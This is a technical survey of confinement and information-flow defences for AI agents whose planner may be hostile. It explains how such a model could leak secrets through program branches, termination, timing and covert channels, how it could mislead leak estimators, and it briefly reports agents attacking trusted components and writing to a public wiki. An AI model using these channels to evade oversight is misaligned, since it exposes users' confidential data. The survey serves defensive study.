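Once the assistant had read the budget, it could not send anything to anyone except Alice and Bob. This restriction led the Microsoft researchers to settle for explicit secrecy. No more selective restriction is available for a planner that chooses each call as it goes, because nobody can tell which of its decisions the budget influenced.

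### What hiding the file achieves

In the full FIDES design, the planner would see only the name of a variable that holds the budget, so it could not paraphrase or encode the figures. Passing the variable to the email tool would not help, because the label would go with it. Opening the variable would bring both the figures and their label into the planner's context.

The planner can still use data it has not seen. In FIDES, it can ask the quarantined model yes-or-no questions about the budget, and a policy may allow a public action based on an answer. But Kolluri and colleagues used the same model for planning and for quarantined queries, as the original FIDES tests did. If that model is hostile, the quarantined copy probably is too, and it has read the whole file. The fixed format still limits each answer to one bit, but nothing guarantees that the answer is true.

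CaMeL and SPA go further, because their planner finishes its program before the agent reads any data. A hostile planner then cannot base its plan on the budget, but it can write a program that branches on it. The program might send one of two harmless messages, depending on whether the budget exceeds some figure. The recipient can infer the answer from the message, even though the planner never sees which one was sent. Hiding the file thus stops the planner from copying or summarising it, but does not stop leaks through the program's branches.

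### How small leaks add up

Suppose the checks now block all direct copying, but an outsider can see which of eight permitted calls the agent makes. Each call can carry up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With twenty calls there are 8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ possible sequences, so together they can carry up to 60 bits. In general, m calls with n visible choices each can carry up to

m log₂ n bits.

A budget total below 100 million, in whole dollars, fits into 27 bits, or nine such calls. A 256-bit cryptographic key would take 86. These counts assume that each call leaks as much as it can. Calls may leak less in practice, because a planner that also has to finish Alice's task cannot choose freely at every step, and the receiver has to know what the choices mean. But someone setting a policy usually can't tell which choices the task required, so it is safer to assume the maximum.

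Small answers about hidden data add up in the same way, and FIDES's type labels do not count them. The missing piece is a cumulative budget. If the planner's questions allow k₁, k₂, …, kₘ possible answers, the software should return the next answer only while

log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + … + log₂ kₘ ≤ B,

where B is the total number of bits the owner is prepared to lose. The limit holds even if the planner chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, because there are still at most 2^B different sets of answers it could end up with. The count has to belong to the secret and carry over from one session to the next, or the planner could get a new allowance by starting again.

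*L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend and improve themselves, describes a ledger of this kind. It charges the agent when it reads information of a given kind, rather than when it sends something. The reason is that after a model has processed what it read, no label remains attached to individual parts of its output. The information follows a chain from the secret to the agent's state and from there to its output. Processing cannot add information about the secret, so

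I(secret; output) ≤ I(secret; state),

where I(X; Y) is the number of bits that Y reveals about X. This is the data-processing inequality. If an agent has read 64 bytes of private data and sends two requests of 50 bytes each, it can have leaked at most 64 bytes, although it sent 100. If it has read far more than it sends, the size of its messages gives the lower limit.

A limit based on message size misses anything the planner reveals by other means, such as the timing of its messages. A limit based on what the planner has read covers those leaks too, because it cannot reveal more than it has learnt. However, this limit gives little protection once the planner has read an entire file. If that file is a 50-kilobyte budget file, the ledger guarantees only that the planner will leak no more than 50 kilobytes.

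A ledger therefore works best when the file is also hidden from the planner. If the planner never sees the file and receives twenty yes-or-no answers about it, it can pass on at most 20 bits by any route. The quarantined model has read everything, so the counted answers must be its only output. If a program branches on the budget, the ledger must also count each branch, even though the planner doesn't see the result.

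*L3M* shows how to arrange a task so that little information needs to cross the boundary. A private agent sends a public agent a short brief, the public agent searches the web and returns a menu of N options, and the private agent replies with its selection. The reply carries at most log₂ N bits (one byte for 256 options), however much private data went into the choice. If the private agent wrote the brief after reading secrets, the bits in the brief count toward the total too.

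This kind of counting works only with fixed formats or small reads. For ordinary prose, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much each output reveals about each source. One proposed method is to remove or alter an input and measure how the agent's actions change. The paper presents this as an open research problem. A hostile model would make it harder, because the model could behave differently on inputs that weren't tested.

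### Which leaks control-dependence tracking closes

Strict control-dependence tracking stops the program that sends one of two harmless messages depending on the budget, because both messages carry the budget's label and neither can go to Eve. *PolicySniff* (2026), a study of leaks through shared graphics processors, notes that CaMeL's strict mode also handles the examples where an error changes what an observer sees afterwards. Programs in CaMeL's interpreter have no access to a clock, which removes one timing leak.

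The gaps in CaMeL's strict mode matter more with a hostile planner, because the planner writes the program and can look for them. One gap involves skipped branches. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version for several agents inherits it, and call fixing it important future work. Garby and colleagues close it with an old rule from research on run-time monitors. Under this rule, if code inside a secret-dependent branch tries to change something labelled public, the interpreter stops the run instead of raising the label. Stopping can itself reveal a bit of information, which their guarantee permits.

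One bit per run becomes a serious leak if the planner can keep trying, and the designs deal with this in different ways:

- SPA gives the planner one attempt per query.
- *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends that operations return a structured result marked as success or failure, so that the program can continue along the same path in both cases.
- Garby and colleagues' agent has a practice mode, in which the planner tests and repairs its program on artificial data. Only the finished program runs on the real data, so the error messages that guide the repairs reveal nothing about it.

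A hostile planner could still write a finished program that stops for some secrets and completes for others. An outsider who can see the difference learns up to one bit from each run, so these runs also need to count against a budget.

It is hard to tell how many tasks an agent loses to tracking control dependence and how many to the other checks. Girrens and Wang attribute most of SPA's lost tasks to integrity rules. Garby and colleagues' agent tracks every flow in its language and still completed twice as many banking runs with GPT-5.2 as CaMeL did with its policies on. This suggests that thorough tracking need not lose many tasks when the plan is a program. But the evidence is thin, because each agent's 48 runs repeat only 16 tasks and the 95% confidence interval extends about 19 percentage points either way.

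Some tasks, such as telling callers whether Alice is free, will always conflict with strict tracking. The system must either refuse such a task or treat the reply as a declassification, and someone other than the planner should decide how much a declassified reply may reveal.

### Labelling the model's own output as untrusted

The direct way to fix the integrity policy is to label everything the model writes as untrusted from the start. The "either" policy then depends only on the reader check, which blocks the email to Eve but still allows the summary for Bob.

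*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the reasoning for this repair. It places the model outside the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the policy to be enforced. That base includes the operating system, the sandbox, the policy, the labels and the code that updates them, and the reference monitor, which checks each requested action before it happens. The paper neither assumes nor rules out that the model is misaligned or contains a backdoor, and aims to block prohibited actions "regardless of their cause". It also treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted components, which OpenAI's agents turned out to be in July 2026. Every interface the model can reach must therefore withstand deliberate misuse, just as an operating system must safely handle any request from a hostile program.

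*APPA* (2026), another design for labelling data in agents, takes a similar position. Its label rules hold whatever tool calls the model proposes, although it lists only injections, hallucinations and poor reasoning as causes of bad calls. This property is necessary but not enough. FIDES's checks also run in ordinary software that the model cannot skip, but a policy that accepts the planner's decision as a reason to release data weakens them, because it in effect puts the planner back into the trusted computing base. A developer who asks a language model to write the policy, or to judge each action against it, creates the same dependence on a model.

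The repair sharply reduces what the agent can do without a person's approval. In the FIDES agent, all 21 tools with an integrity-only policy would need approval for every call, including those that book a hotel, delete an email, create a file or pay a bill. The tool that adds calendar participants would also need approval for every call. Only the five tools under the "either" policy, which send messages, create calendar events and append to files, could run without approval, and only when every recipient is allowed to read the data.

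Kolluri and colleagues' measurements give an idea of how much the checks reduce an agent's autonomy. They ran four agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, a model well behind the frontier by late 2026, and recorded how many tasks each agent completed without any approval.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval |
| --- | --- |
| Every consequential call needs approval | 24.3% |
| Basic label checks | 35.5% |
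| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

All four agents assume an honest planner, but the first two rows give lower and upper bounds for the repaired design. A basic agent with the repair would need approval less often than the first agent, because it could send messages to authorised readers without asking. It would need approval at least as often as the second, which also allows calls when the context is trusted. If the planner behaved the same way in each case, the repaired agent would complete between 24.3% and 35.5% of tasks without approval. FIDES and Prudentia do better mainly because they keep untrusted text out of the context, which doesn't help the integrity check if the context is untrusted from the start.

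The repair would disrupt web browsing more. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments and upvote posts on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals. It hides text written by other users and treats the rest of the page as trusted, so its clicks and typing pass the integrity check. With the repair, each click would need approval. On the simulated GitLab site, where tasks are as small as posting a comment, agents without label checks averaged 2.9 to 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model.

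Prudentia's method of reducing approvals would also stop working. It can prompt the user to endorse untrusted data, which marks the data as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement lets the agent do all ten without separate approvals. But endorsing the email doesn't make the planner trusted, so Alice would still have to approve each job.

A milder change is to remove the planner's power to endorse data. When Garby and colleagues did this to their agent, the number of banking runs completed fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. This reduces task completion much less than the full repair does, but it solves less of the problem because the agent still treats the plan as trusted.

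A person can restore some of the lost autonomy by setting limits before the planner starts. *Continuity* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a system that assumes a hostile planner and requires a signed grant for each task. The grant lists the permitted tools and kinds of effect, limits individual fields such as an amount, and caps how sensitive the data may be. The planner can propose any action, but the component that carries it out needs a single-use permit for that exact action, which the software issues only if the proposal fits the grant. For Alice's request, the grant could allow a single email to Bob.

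In Zheng and Yang's tests, the system completed all 700 legitimate tasks automatically, referred all 200 ambiguous ones to a person and prevented any harmful effect in 2,560 attack runs. The tests inserted prepared faults into the software and did not use a model searching for weaknesses, so they show that the checks work as specified. A grant also leaves the planner some freedom within the permitted action, such as what to write in Bob's summary and when to send it. Zheng and Yang do not try to prevent covert channels.

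## Confining the whole process instead of tracking each value

CaMeL tracks individual values through a program, but a hostile planner writes that program. Security researchers faced the same difficulty with ordinary software in the 2000s, when they applied taint tracking to malicious programs. Taint tracking carries labels along at run time as a program copies and combines data, and researchers had developed it to protect benign programs that contained bugs.

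### Taint tracking against malicious programs

When a program is honest, the danger comes from outside data. If a stranger's text ends up inside a database command, the tracker raises an alarm, because the developer probably didn't intend that. A tracker built for this job can ignore implicit flows. As Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar (2008) explain in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, the implicit flows in honest software seem too small to matter, and an attacker who doesn't write the code cannot add more.

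The attacker writes a malicious program's code, so neither reason applies. Cavallaro and colleagues considered how a defender might respond, using the example of a detector for bots, which are programs that carry out commands sent over the network. The detector raises an alarm when network data determines part of a sensitive operation, such as which file a program opens. If the detector tracks only copied data, the attacker can get any amount of information past it through implicit flows.

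The defender can also track control dependence, as CaMeL's strict mode does, which makes evasion harder but causes false alarms. A weather program might download a report and choose a file name to suit its format. The name then depends on network data, just as it would in a bot. The developer of an honest program can mark such cases as authorised exceptions, but the defender can't trust exceptions marked by a malicious developer. The tracker still misses dependences created by branches the program skips. To catch them, it would have to work out what those branches would have changed, which is impractical for most compiled software.

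That leaves the cautious assumption that anything an untrusted program writes may contain anything it has read. Once the program reads a secret, all its later output must be labeled secret. Cavallaro and colleagues point out that tracking values inside the program then gains nothing, because a much simpler system could produce the same labels by watching only what enters and leaves the running process.

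A later test on phones measured the problem. TaintDroid, a modified version of Android, labels private data such as contacts and location, and warns the user when an app sends it over the network. It worked well on ordinary apps. In 2010 its developers monitored 30 popular ones and found that 20 potentially misused private data. In 2013 Sarwar, Mehani and colleagues tested TaintDroid against an app written to evade it, in *On the Effectiveness of Dynamic Taint Analysis*.

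Some of the twelve evasion methods tested against TaintDroid used implicit flows, and others used parts of the phone that it did not monitor. With each method, the app sent a harmless item, then the phone's 15-byte identity number, then another harmless item, so the test could reveal both missed leaks and false alarms. TaintDroid caught the number when the app sent it undisguised, but the released version missed all twelve evasions. A later revision caught one of them, then raised a false alarm about the harmless item that followed.

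The evasions were also fast. One of them leaked an 11-kilobyte audio recording in 0.8 seconds, compared with just under 0.4 seconds for sending it openly. Sarwar and colleagues concluded that taint tracking can help developers check their own code but will not stop a motivated attacker. They attributed part of the problem to the fact that taint tracking was designed to help developers but was now being used against them.

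CaMeL's interpreter is better placed than TaintDroid to track values, because it runs a small language and controls every operation in it. But like TaintDroid, it has to follow those values through code written by an untrusted party.

### HiStar and the virus scanner

HiStar, an operating system from 2006, is built on the cautious assumption. It attaches labels to running programs, files and devices, and checks every flow between them without looking at what happens inside a program. In *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues use a virus scanner as an example. The scanner has to read all of a user's private files, and its update program has to use the network. If an attacker controls both, the scanner can pass a file to the update program, which sends it out. Linux offers so many ways for two programs to communicate that blocking them one at a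 time is error-prone.

A HiStar label gives a level in each of many categories. The default level is 1, and level 3 is the most restricted. Information may flow from A to B only if, in every category c,

label_A(c) ≤ label_B(c).

A program that creates a category owns it. Only an owner can ignore the restriction or share that power with another program. When a user called Bob scans his files, the following happens:

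1. Bob starts a small program called wrap, which has access to his files.
2. Wrap creates a new category, v, and starts the scanner at level 3 in v. It also creates a private directory at level 3 for the scanner's temporary files.
3. The scanner reads Bob's files and starts any helper programs it needs, which are subject to the same restriction.
4. If the scanner tries to use the network, HiStar compares the scanner's level in v, which is 3, with the network's, which is 1, and refuses. The update program and Bob's own files are also at level 1, so the scanner can neither pass data to the update program nor alter the files.
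5. The scanner gives its result to wrap. As the owner of v, wrap can display the result on Bob's screen.

The scanner has more than 40,000 lines of code and wrap has 110. HiStar guarantees that the scanner's data can reach the network only if an owner of v takes part, and wrap is the only owner. Bob therefore has to trust wrap and the core of the operating system, but he can run the scanner without knowing anything about its code. Implicit flows don't weaken this guarantee, because everything the scanner does is at level 3, whichever branches it takes.

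HiStar also avoids the problem with labels that change during a run. Files keep the label they started with. A running program can raise its own label to read something more restricted, but it has to do so before it reads, so the change can't depend on the secret. After that, the program cannot write to a public file whatever the secret is, so a missing write reveals nothing about the secret.

Flume brought similar labels to Linux in 2007. According to Kim and colleagues, it restricted reading more than necessary. If a process had a public network connection open, Flume blocked it from reading a confidential file, even if the process never used the connection.

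HiStar still leaks some information. A restricted program can change how busy the processor is, and an unrestricted one can detect the delay. Zeldovich and colleagues acknowledge this and offer only partial remedies, such as limiting which programs can get copies of restricted data.

Bob's case is also easier than many agent tasks because the scanner's result goes to Bob, who is already allowed to read the files. The wrap program can therefore pass the result on without judging its contents. If the result were a report for an outsider, someone would have to decide whether it was safe to release, and wrap's 110 lines of code could not make that decision for a page of prose.

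### Ryoan and the untrusted service

HiStar protects data on a computer whose operating system the user trusts. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) addresses a harder case that closely resembles Lampson's. A user wants a company to process tax records or genetic data, but trusts neither the company's program nor the company's computers that run it. The two may cooperate to steal the data.

Ryoan runs the program in a sandbox inside an enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypts and shields from the machine's own operating system. Before sending anything, the user checks a signed statement from the processor that the enclave is running genuine Ryoan code. The user also specifies which programs may handle the data and how they connect to each other. Ryoan then applies these rules:

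- Each program receives the data once and cannot use permanent storage after that.
- The sandbox itself handles most of the requests that a program would normally make to the operating system. Otherwise a program could encode data in the number and size of its requests.
- The size of the output depends only on the size of the input, so its length reveals nothing about the contents.
- Ryoan clears the program's memory between requests, so it cannot carry one user's data over to the next.

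Hunt and colleagues built working examples for filtering email, analysing health data, processing images and translating text. They did not try to close channels based on running time or the processor's hardware. However, a program handles each request in a single pass, so it can use its running time as a signal only once per request.

A quarantined model of the kind used in FIDES and CaMeL would fit these rules fairly well. It has no tools, receives one text and returns one answer, and the software could pad that answer to a fixed length. A planner that chooses each call as it goes would not fit, because it needs the result of one call before choosing the next, and every call observable by an outsider is another chance to leak data. An agent designer who wants Ryoan's protection therefore has to divide the work into single requests or have the planner commit to its plan in advance.

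### What a program can reveal by stopping

Many of the guarantees in this field, including the one that Garby and colleagues proved for agents, leave a known gap. They allow a secret to affect whether a program finishes. The property is termination-insensitive noninterference. For two starting states s₁ and s₂ and a program C,

if s₁ =_L s₂ and both runs finish, then Cs₁ =_L Cs₂.

If one of the runs never finishes, the condition places no requirement on the pair. Researchers accept this because the alternative is to reject any program with a loop whose length depends on a secret, including many useful ones. The gap also looked small, because someone watching a program that runs once and gives its result at the end can learn at most one bit from whether it finishes.

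Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that the one-bit estimate fails for programs that produce output as they run. Suppose a program can send up to N public messages. The property prevents a secret from changing what the messages contain, but the secret can still determine when they stop. An observer can therefore see any of N + 1 outcomes, from no messages to all N, so one run can leak up to

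log₂(N + 1) bits.

Each extra bit doubles the number of messages needed. Askarov and colleagues leaked a 32-bit number this way in under six seconds, and proved that an attacker can do no better than this kind of exhaustive search. At that rate, leaking a 27-bit budget figure would take about a fifth of a second. A 256-bit random key is safe because leaking it would take 2²²⁴ times as long as leaking the 32-bit number. The gap therefore matters for secrets that are short or easy to guess, such as a price, a name from a known list or a yes-or-no decision.

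This protection applies only to one run of one process. If an attacker can start a program repeatedly, each run could reveal a different bit of the key, so 256 runs would be enough to reveal all of it. Several processes that can stop independently have the same effect. Agents commonly retry failed steps and run commands in parallel, so a designer cannot assume a single run.

Process labels narrow the gap because an outsider receives no output from a process that has read secrets. The gap reappears when a trusted program waits for a confined one to finish and then does something an outsider can see.

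### A model's context as a single process

A language model's context behaves like a HiStar process. The context label applies the same cautious rule that Cavallaro and colleagues arrived at for malicious programs.

The resulting label creep can set in quickly. Suppose an assistant reads three files whose permitted readers are Alice, Bob and Carol for the first, Alice, Bob and Dan for the second, and Alice, Carol and Dan for the third. Any two of the files have two readers in common, but all three have only Alice:

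{A, B, C} ∩ {A, B, D} ∩ {A, C, D} = {A}.

After three files, the assistant can write only to Alice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the end state as label explosion, in which all data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. This is less of a problem in operating systems because a process usually does one job and then ends. A virus scanner reads Bob's files, reports and stops, whereas an assistant's conversation may cover a day's work on unrelated subjects.

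Starting a new conversation clears the context label. This is safe only if anything the planner saved during the old conversation keeps its label, as stored results do in SPA.

### Could a hostile model mislead more precise labels?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes three research directions that could make the labels on a model's output more precise. They look promising for a model that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a hostile model could distort the results of each one.

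One approach is to estimate how much each output reveals about each source, but an average can hide a rare, serious leak. If a model reveals a 256-bit key in one reply out of a thousand, the average is about 0.26 bits per reply, which looks negligible even though one reply contains the whole key. A hostile model might also phrase its output so that the estimator fails to recognise the secret. An estimate is safe to rely on only if it is an upper limit that holds however the model behaves, and for free text such limits are usually far too high to be useful.

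The method of removing or altering an input and watching for a change provides direct evidence about the alternatives tested, but noninterference is a claim about every possible secret. Suppose the model's behaviour changes for only one alternative in a thousand. Then 100 alternatives chosen at random will all miss the change about 90% of the time:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The test can give wrong results even with an honest model. If two files contain the same figure, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so the test would clear both. A hostile model could also behave differently when an input looks altered.

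The remaining proposal is for researchers to look inside the model, work out an algorithm that describes what it computes, and apply ordinary flow analysis to that algorithm. Of the three proposals, this is the hardest for the model to mislead, because nothing it writes can directly influence the result. But the analysis can miss a leak if the algorithm matches the model only on the inputs that researchers have tried, or omits a small part of the computation. To rule that out, researchers would need a proof that the algorithm covers all of the model's behaviour, and no one has such a proof for a large model.

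A designer who wants shorter labels and does not trust the model must use the cruder method of keeping restricted text out of the context.

### Splitting the context

Kim and colleagues describe an earlier system, RTBAS, that predicts which inputs the next step will need and removes more restricted ones from the context. A wrong prediction may spoil the task, but a hostile model cannot leak text that is no longer in its context. This holds only if the software also removes everything the model wrote after reading the restricted text, because the model could have copied the secret into its own messages.

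Another way to split the context is to give part of the work to a separate agent. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes its actions as Haskell programs, whose types show which effects they may have, such as reading a file or using the network. The developer states the permitted type, and a checker rejects any program that doesn't match it before the program can run. To control information flow, the system uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps one label for a whole computation and raises it with each read.

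An agent can start a sub-agent inside an isolated computation. The sub-agent's label rises as it reads data, and its answer comes back sealed under that label, so the main agent's own label does not change. Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent can also use tools, because the label checks restrict what it does after reading untrusted data.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on the Slack tasks from AgentDojo, forcing every sub-agent that received injected text to carry out the attacker's instructions. With the policies on, all 735 attacks failed against each of four models. Without them, up to 42% succeeded. The models completed 494 to 558 of 735 tasks without the policies, but only 294 to 351 with them.

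The type checker applies the same rules to a program whether its author is honest or hostile, so this approach carries over well to a hostile planner. The policy used in the tests is less suitable because it reduces an agent's privileges only when the agent reads untrusted data. A developer would need to add confidentiality rules that apply in every context.

### Flowsh and the command line

Much of what agents do now goes through the shell, the command line of an operating system. A single command can start other programs, open files that the agent never named and contact several servers, so its text is a poor guide to its effects. Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues presented in November 2026, doesn't try to predict them. It treats each command much as HiStar treats the virus scanner, with one label for the command and everything it starts:

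label(command) = label(context) ⊔ label(arguments) ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of servers contacted.

The command runs in a sandbox, where a monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file it opens. Flowsh counts an opened file as fully read. If the monitor loses any records, Flowsh assumes that the command may have read every file.

All network traffic passes through a proxy, which checks each request before sending it, because a request can't be taken back once it is sent. Flowsh treats even a request to fetch a page as sending data. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents that were only supposed to read the web wrote to a public wiki.

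Flowsh holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer until the command ends, then applies them if the policy allows it and otherwise asks the user. It stores the command's label with each changed file, so an agent that opens the file later inherits the restrictions.

The researchers tested Flowsh with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and on 17 office and research tasks of their own. They ran each task three times. They compared Flowsh with three sandboxes that have fixed rules and with a basic label system that asks for approval before every shell command. The table shows results with an ideal approver, who refused every call that an attack had influenced and allowed the rest.

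| Defence | Own tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench completed | Approvals per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Basic labels | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

The lax sandbox allows everything, so it needs an approval for each call that might be unsafe. Flowsh needed approval for far fewer calls because it could detect that most commands had touched nothing sensitive. On Terminal-Bench, only 29 of its 181 completed runs involved any approval. It failed 86 of the 267 runs, but 44 of those were on tasks that the lax sandbox never completed either. Another 21 failed because Flowsh ends all of a command's programs when the command finishes, and those tasks needed a program such as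 a server to keep running.

A separate test had no approver. The sandboxes allowed any action their rules permitted, and the label systems blocked any action they could not show to be safe. The attack column covers 19 injection attacks built on the researchers' own tasks and excludes runs where the injected text never reached the model.

| Defence | Own tasks completed | Terminal-Bench completed | Successful attacks |
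| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Basic labels | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

In the test mentioned earlier, the attacker dictates everything the model writes after the injection, so Flowsh's result doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation. Eleven of the attacks tried to alter a protected file that would later run code, and eight tried to send confidential data to the attacker's server. All had a fixed, direct goal, so the test provides no evidence about an attacker who looks for faint signals.

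Flowsh's threat model still treats the language model as trusted. Its network policy also makes the usual exception for trusted contexts, and a hostile model could exploit that exception.

Kim and colleagues point out that a developer can remove this exception so that Flowsh also catches leaks that begin in the model, including those caused by a backdoor. They expect the change to require more approvals but did not measure how many. Flowsh completed 30 of 51 runs of the researchers' own tasks without an approver, and 21 of those 30 were on tasks that involved confidential data. The stricter rule could affect any of the 21, depending on how many of their requests went to servers that were allowed to read the data.

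Without the exception, Flowsh would apply the stricter check that FIDES's confidentiality policy lacks. A command's label starts from the context label, so it covers the decision to run the command. A planner that had read the budget would be unable to fetch even a public page from a server outside the budget's reader set.

The same rule would interfere with the researchers' own example, in which an agent compares a confidential design document with papers from the web. The agent would have to download the papers before opening the document, or leave the searching to a separate agent that never sees the document. If the agent then found a reason in the document to search again, it would need someone's approval.

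## Covert channels and limits on their capacity

A label check covers only the operations its designers listed, such as opening a file or sending a network request. A command that has read the budget also keeps the processor busy, fills disk space and takes a certain time to finish, and other users of the machine may notice all three. A hostile planner can use effects like these as covert channels, in Lampson's sense, to signal to a receiver who knows what to look for. Designers have rarely managed to remove every covert channel from a shared machine, so they usually try to limit how much information each one can carry.

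### Storage and timing channels

In a storage channel, the sender changes something the receiver can inspect later, such as the amount of free disk space or whether a meeting room is booked. In a timing channel, the sender affects when something happens or how long it takes, and the receiver needs a clock to read the signal.

A designer can often close a storage channel by dividing up the shared resource. For example, if confined programs have their own disk quota, filling it doesn't affect programs outside. Timing channels are harder to close because programs on the same hardware compete for it, and there is no object to label. Denying programs a clock, as CaMeL does, doesn't stop an outsider who receives the agent's messages from timing them with their own clock.

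### Measuring capacity

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) gives the standard measure. If the sender puts in X and the receiver observes Y, the capacity of the channel is

C = max I(X; Y),

the most bits that Y can reveal about X, over all the proportions in which the sender could use the available signals.

Take a channel that carries one of two signals, such as a fast or a slow reply. Other activity on the machine disturbs it, so the receiver reads each signal correctly with probability a. If both signals are equally easy to misread, the capacity per signal is

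C = 1 − H(a), where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

| Receiver's accuracy | Capacity per signal | Signals needed for a 256-bit key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 bit | 256 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | about 480 |
| 60% | 0.029 bits | about 8,800 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Shannon proved that a sender can make errors as rare as it likes at any rate below the channel's capacity, C, by adding the right redundancy. Noise therefore slows a leak but doesn't stop it, unless there is so much noise that the receiver can only guess.

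To get bits per second, multiply the capacity per signal by the number of signals per second. Timing channels need more care, because their signals take different lengths of time. Suppose the sender can leave a gap of either one second or two. If it uses both equally often, it sends one bit every 1.5 seconds, or 0.667 bits per second. It can do better by using the short gap more often. Shannon's formula for this case gives a capacity of log₂ x, where

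x⁻¹ + x⁻² = 1.

The solution is x ≈ 1.618, so the capacity is 0.694 bits per second. The difference is small here, but a defender who assumes a simple signalling scheme can underestimate the leak.

### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense's 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, sorted systems into security classes. For class B2, builders had to search thoroughly for covert storage channels and measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of each one. Class B3 extended this to timing channels, and the highest class, A1, required formal methods in the search.

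A companion guide from 1993, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, explained how to analyze a system for covert channels. One method uses a table devised by Richard Kemmerer. The analyst lists every attribute of every shared resource, such as a file's size or existence, against every operation a program can request. Each cell records whether the operation can change or reveal the attribute. If a restricted program can change an attribute and an unrestricted one can detect the change, the analyst has found a possible channel.

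The guide also gives a quick estimate of bandwidth. If each exchange carries b bits, then

bandwidth = b / (T_s + T_r + 2T_c),

where T_s is the time the sender needs to set the signal, T_r is the time the receiver needs to read it, and T_c is the time the machine takes to switch between the two programs. The estimate assumes no noise and no competing programs. With one bit per exchange, 4 milliseconds each for setting and reading, and 1 millisecond per switch, the channel carries 100 bits per second. To slow it to 1 bit per second, the builder has to add 990 milliseconds of delay to every exchange, and honest programs that use the same operation will suffer the delay too.

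Builders could remove a channel, slow it with delays or noise, or log its use so that an administrator could catch anyone exploiting it. The Orange Book offered three threshold rates as guidance. The last two columns of the table show how long a leak would take at each rate.

| Threshold | Guidance | 256-bit key | One terabyte of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 bits per second | a faster channel is too fast for a system called secure | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
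| 1 bit per second | a slower channel is acceptable in most settings | 4.3 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 0.1 bits per second | log the use of any faster channel where possible | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |

The highest threshold was roughly the speed of a computer terminal at the time. The middle one allowed for slow channels that were too deeply built into a system to remove cheaply. Neither figure depends on the value or length of the secret, so a channel the Orange Book would accept can leak a key within minutes. The thresholds also apply to each channel separately, while a hostile planner can use several at once and add up their rates.

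Kemmerer's table would be manageable for an agent with a few dozen fixed tools, but much less practical for an agent with a command line, which can start any program on the machine and write new ones.

### The pump

A timing channel appears even when data moves in the permitted direction. Labels allow a public system, Low, to send messages to a secret one, High. For reliable delivery, High has to send Low an acknowledgement of each message. Even if the content of the acknowledgement never varies, High can leak information by choosing when to send it.

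Dropping acknowledgements closes the channel, but then messages get lost. Putting a buffer between the two systems works until the buffer fills up, after which Low has to wait for High again. In 1993 Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed a device they called the pump, which handles each message as follows:

1. Low sends the message to the pump, which stores it in a buffer.
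2. The pump passes the message to High and measures how long High takes to acknowledge it.
3. The pump keeps a running average of the last m of these times.
4. The pump waits for a random time before it acknowledges a message to Low. It draws the wait from an exponential distribution whose mean is the running average.

If High slows down, the acknowledgements to Low also slow down on average, so Low sends less and the buffer rarely fills. But Low never observes the timing of any single acknowledgement from High. Suppose the average over m = 50 acknowledgements from High is one second. If High delays one acknowledgement by a second, the average rises by 0.02 seconds, while the random waits have a standard deviation of one second.

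High can still signal by staying slow or fast for a long stretch, so the pump reduces the channel's capacity but doesn't eliminate it. A larger m reduces the capacity further but makes the pump slower to adapt when High's real workload changes.

The pump would suit a confined agent that receives a steady feed of public documents. In Kim and colleagues' example, somebody could pump a collection of papers to the agent that holds the confidential design, and the agent could then search them without contacting anyone. The pump doesn't help with messages that the agent sends.

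### Fixed and coarsened schedules

For outgoing messages, the usual remedy is to stop the planner from choosing when they are sent. A milder version releases messages only at set times, such as on the minute. If the planner can delay a message by up to k slots, the message's timing can carry at most log₂ k bits.

Rounding message times reduces capacity less than it seems to, because capacity in bits is the logarithm of the number of possible times. Suppose the planner can send a message at any point within an hour, and the receiver can measure the time to the millisecond. There are 3.6 million possible times, so the timing can carry about 22 bits. Rounding to the minute cuts the number of possible times by a factor of 60,000, to 60, but the timing can still carry almost 6 bits.

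The stricter version sends exactly one message of a fixed length in every slot. Extra output from the agent waits in a queue, and if the agent has produced nothing, the software sends filler. Someone watching the network then sees the same pattern whatever the planner does. This delays messages and wastes traffic. The recipient can also open a message and see whether it is filler, so the planner can still send that person up to one bit per slot by choosing whether to produce output.

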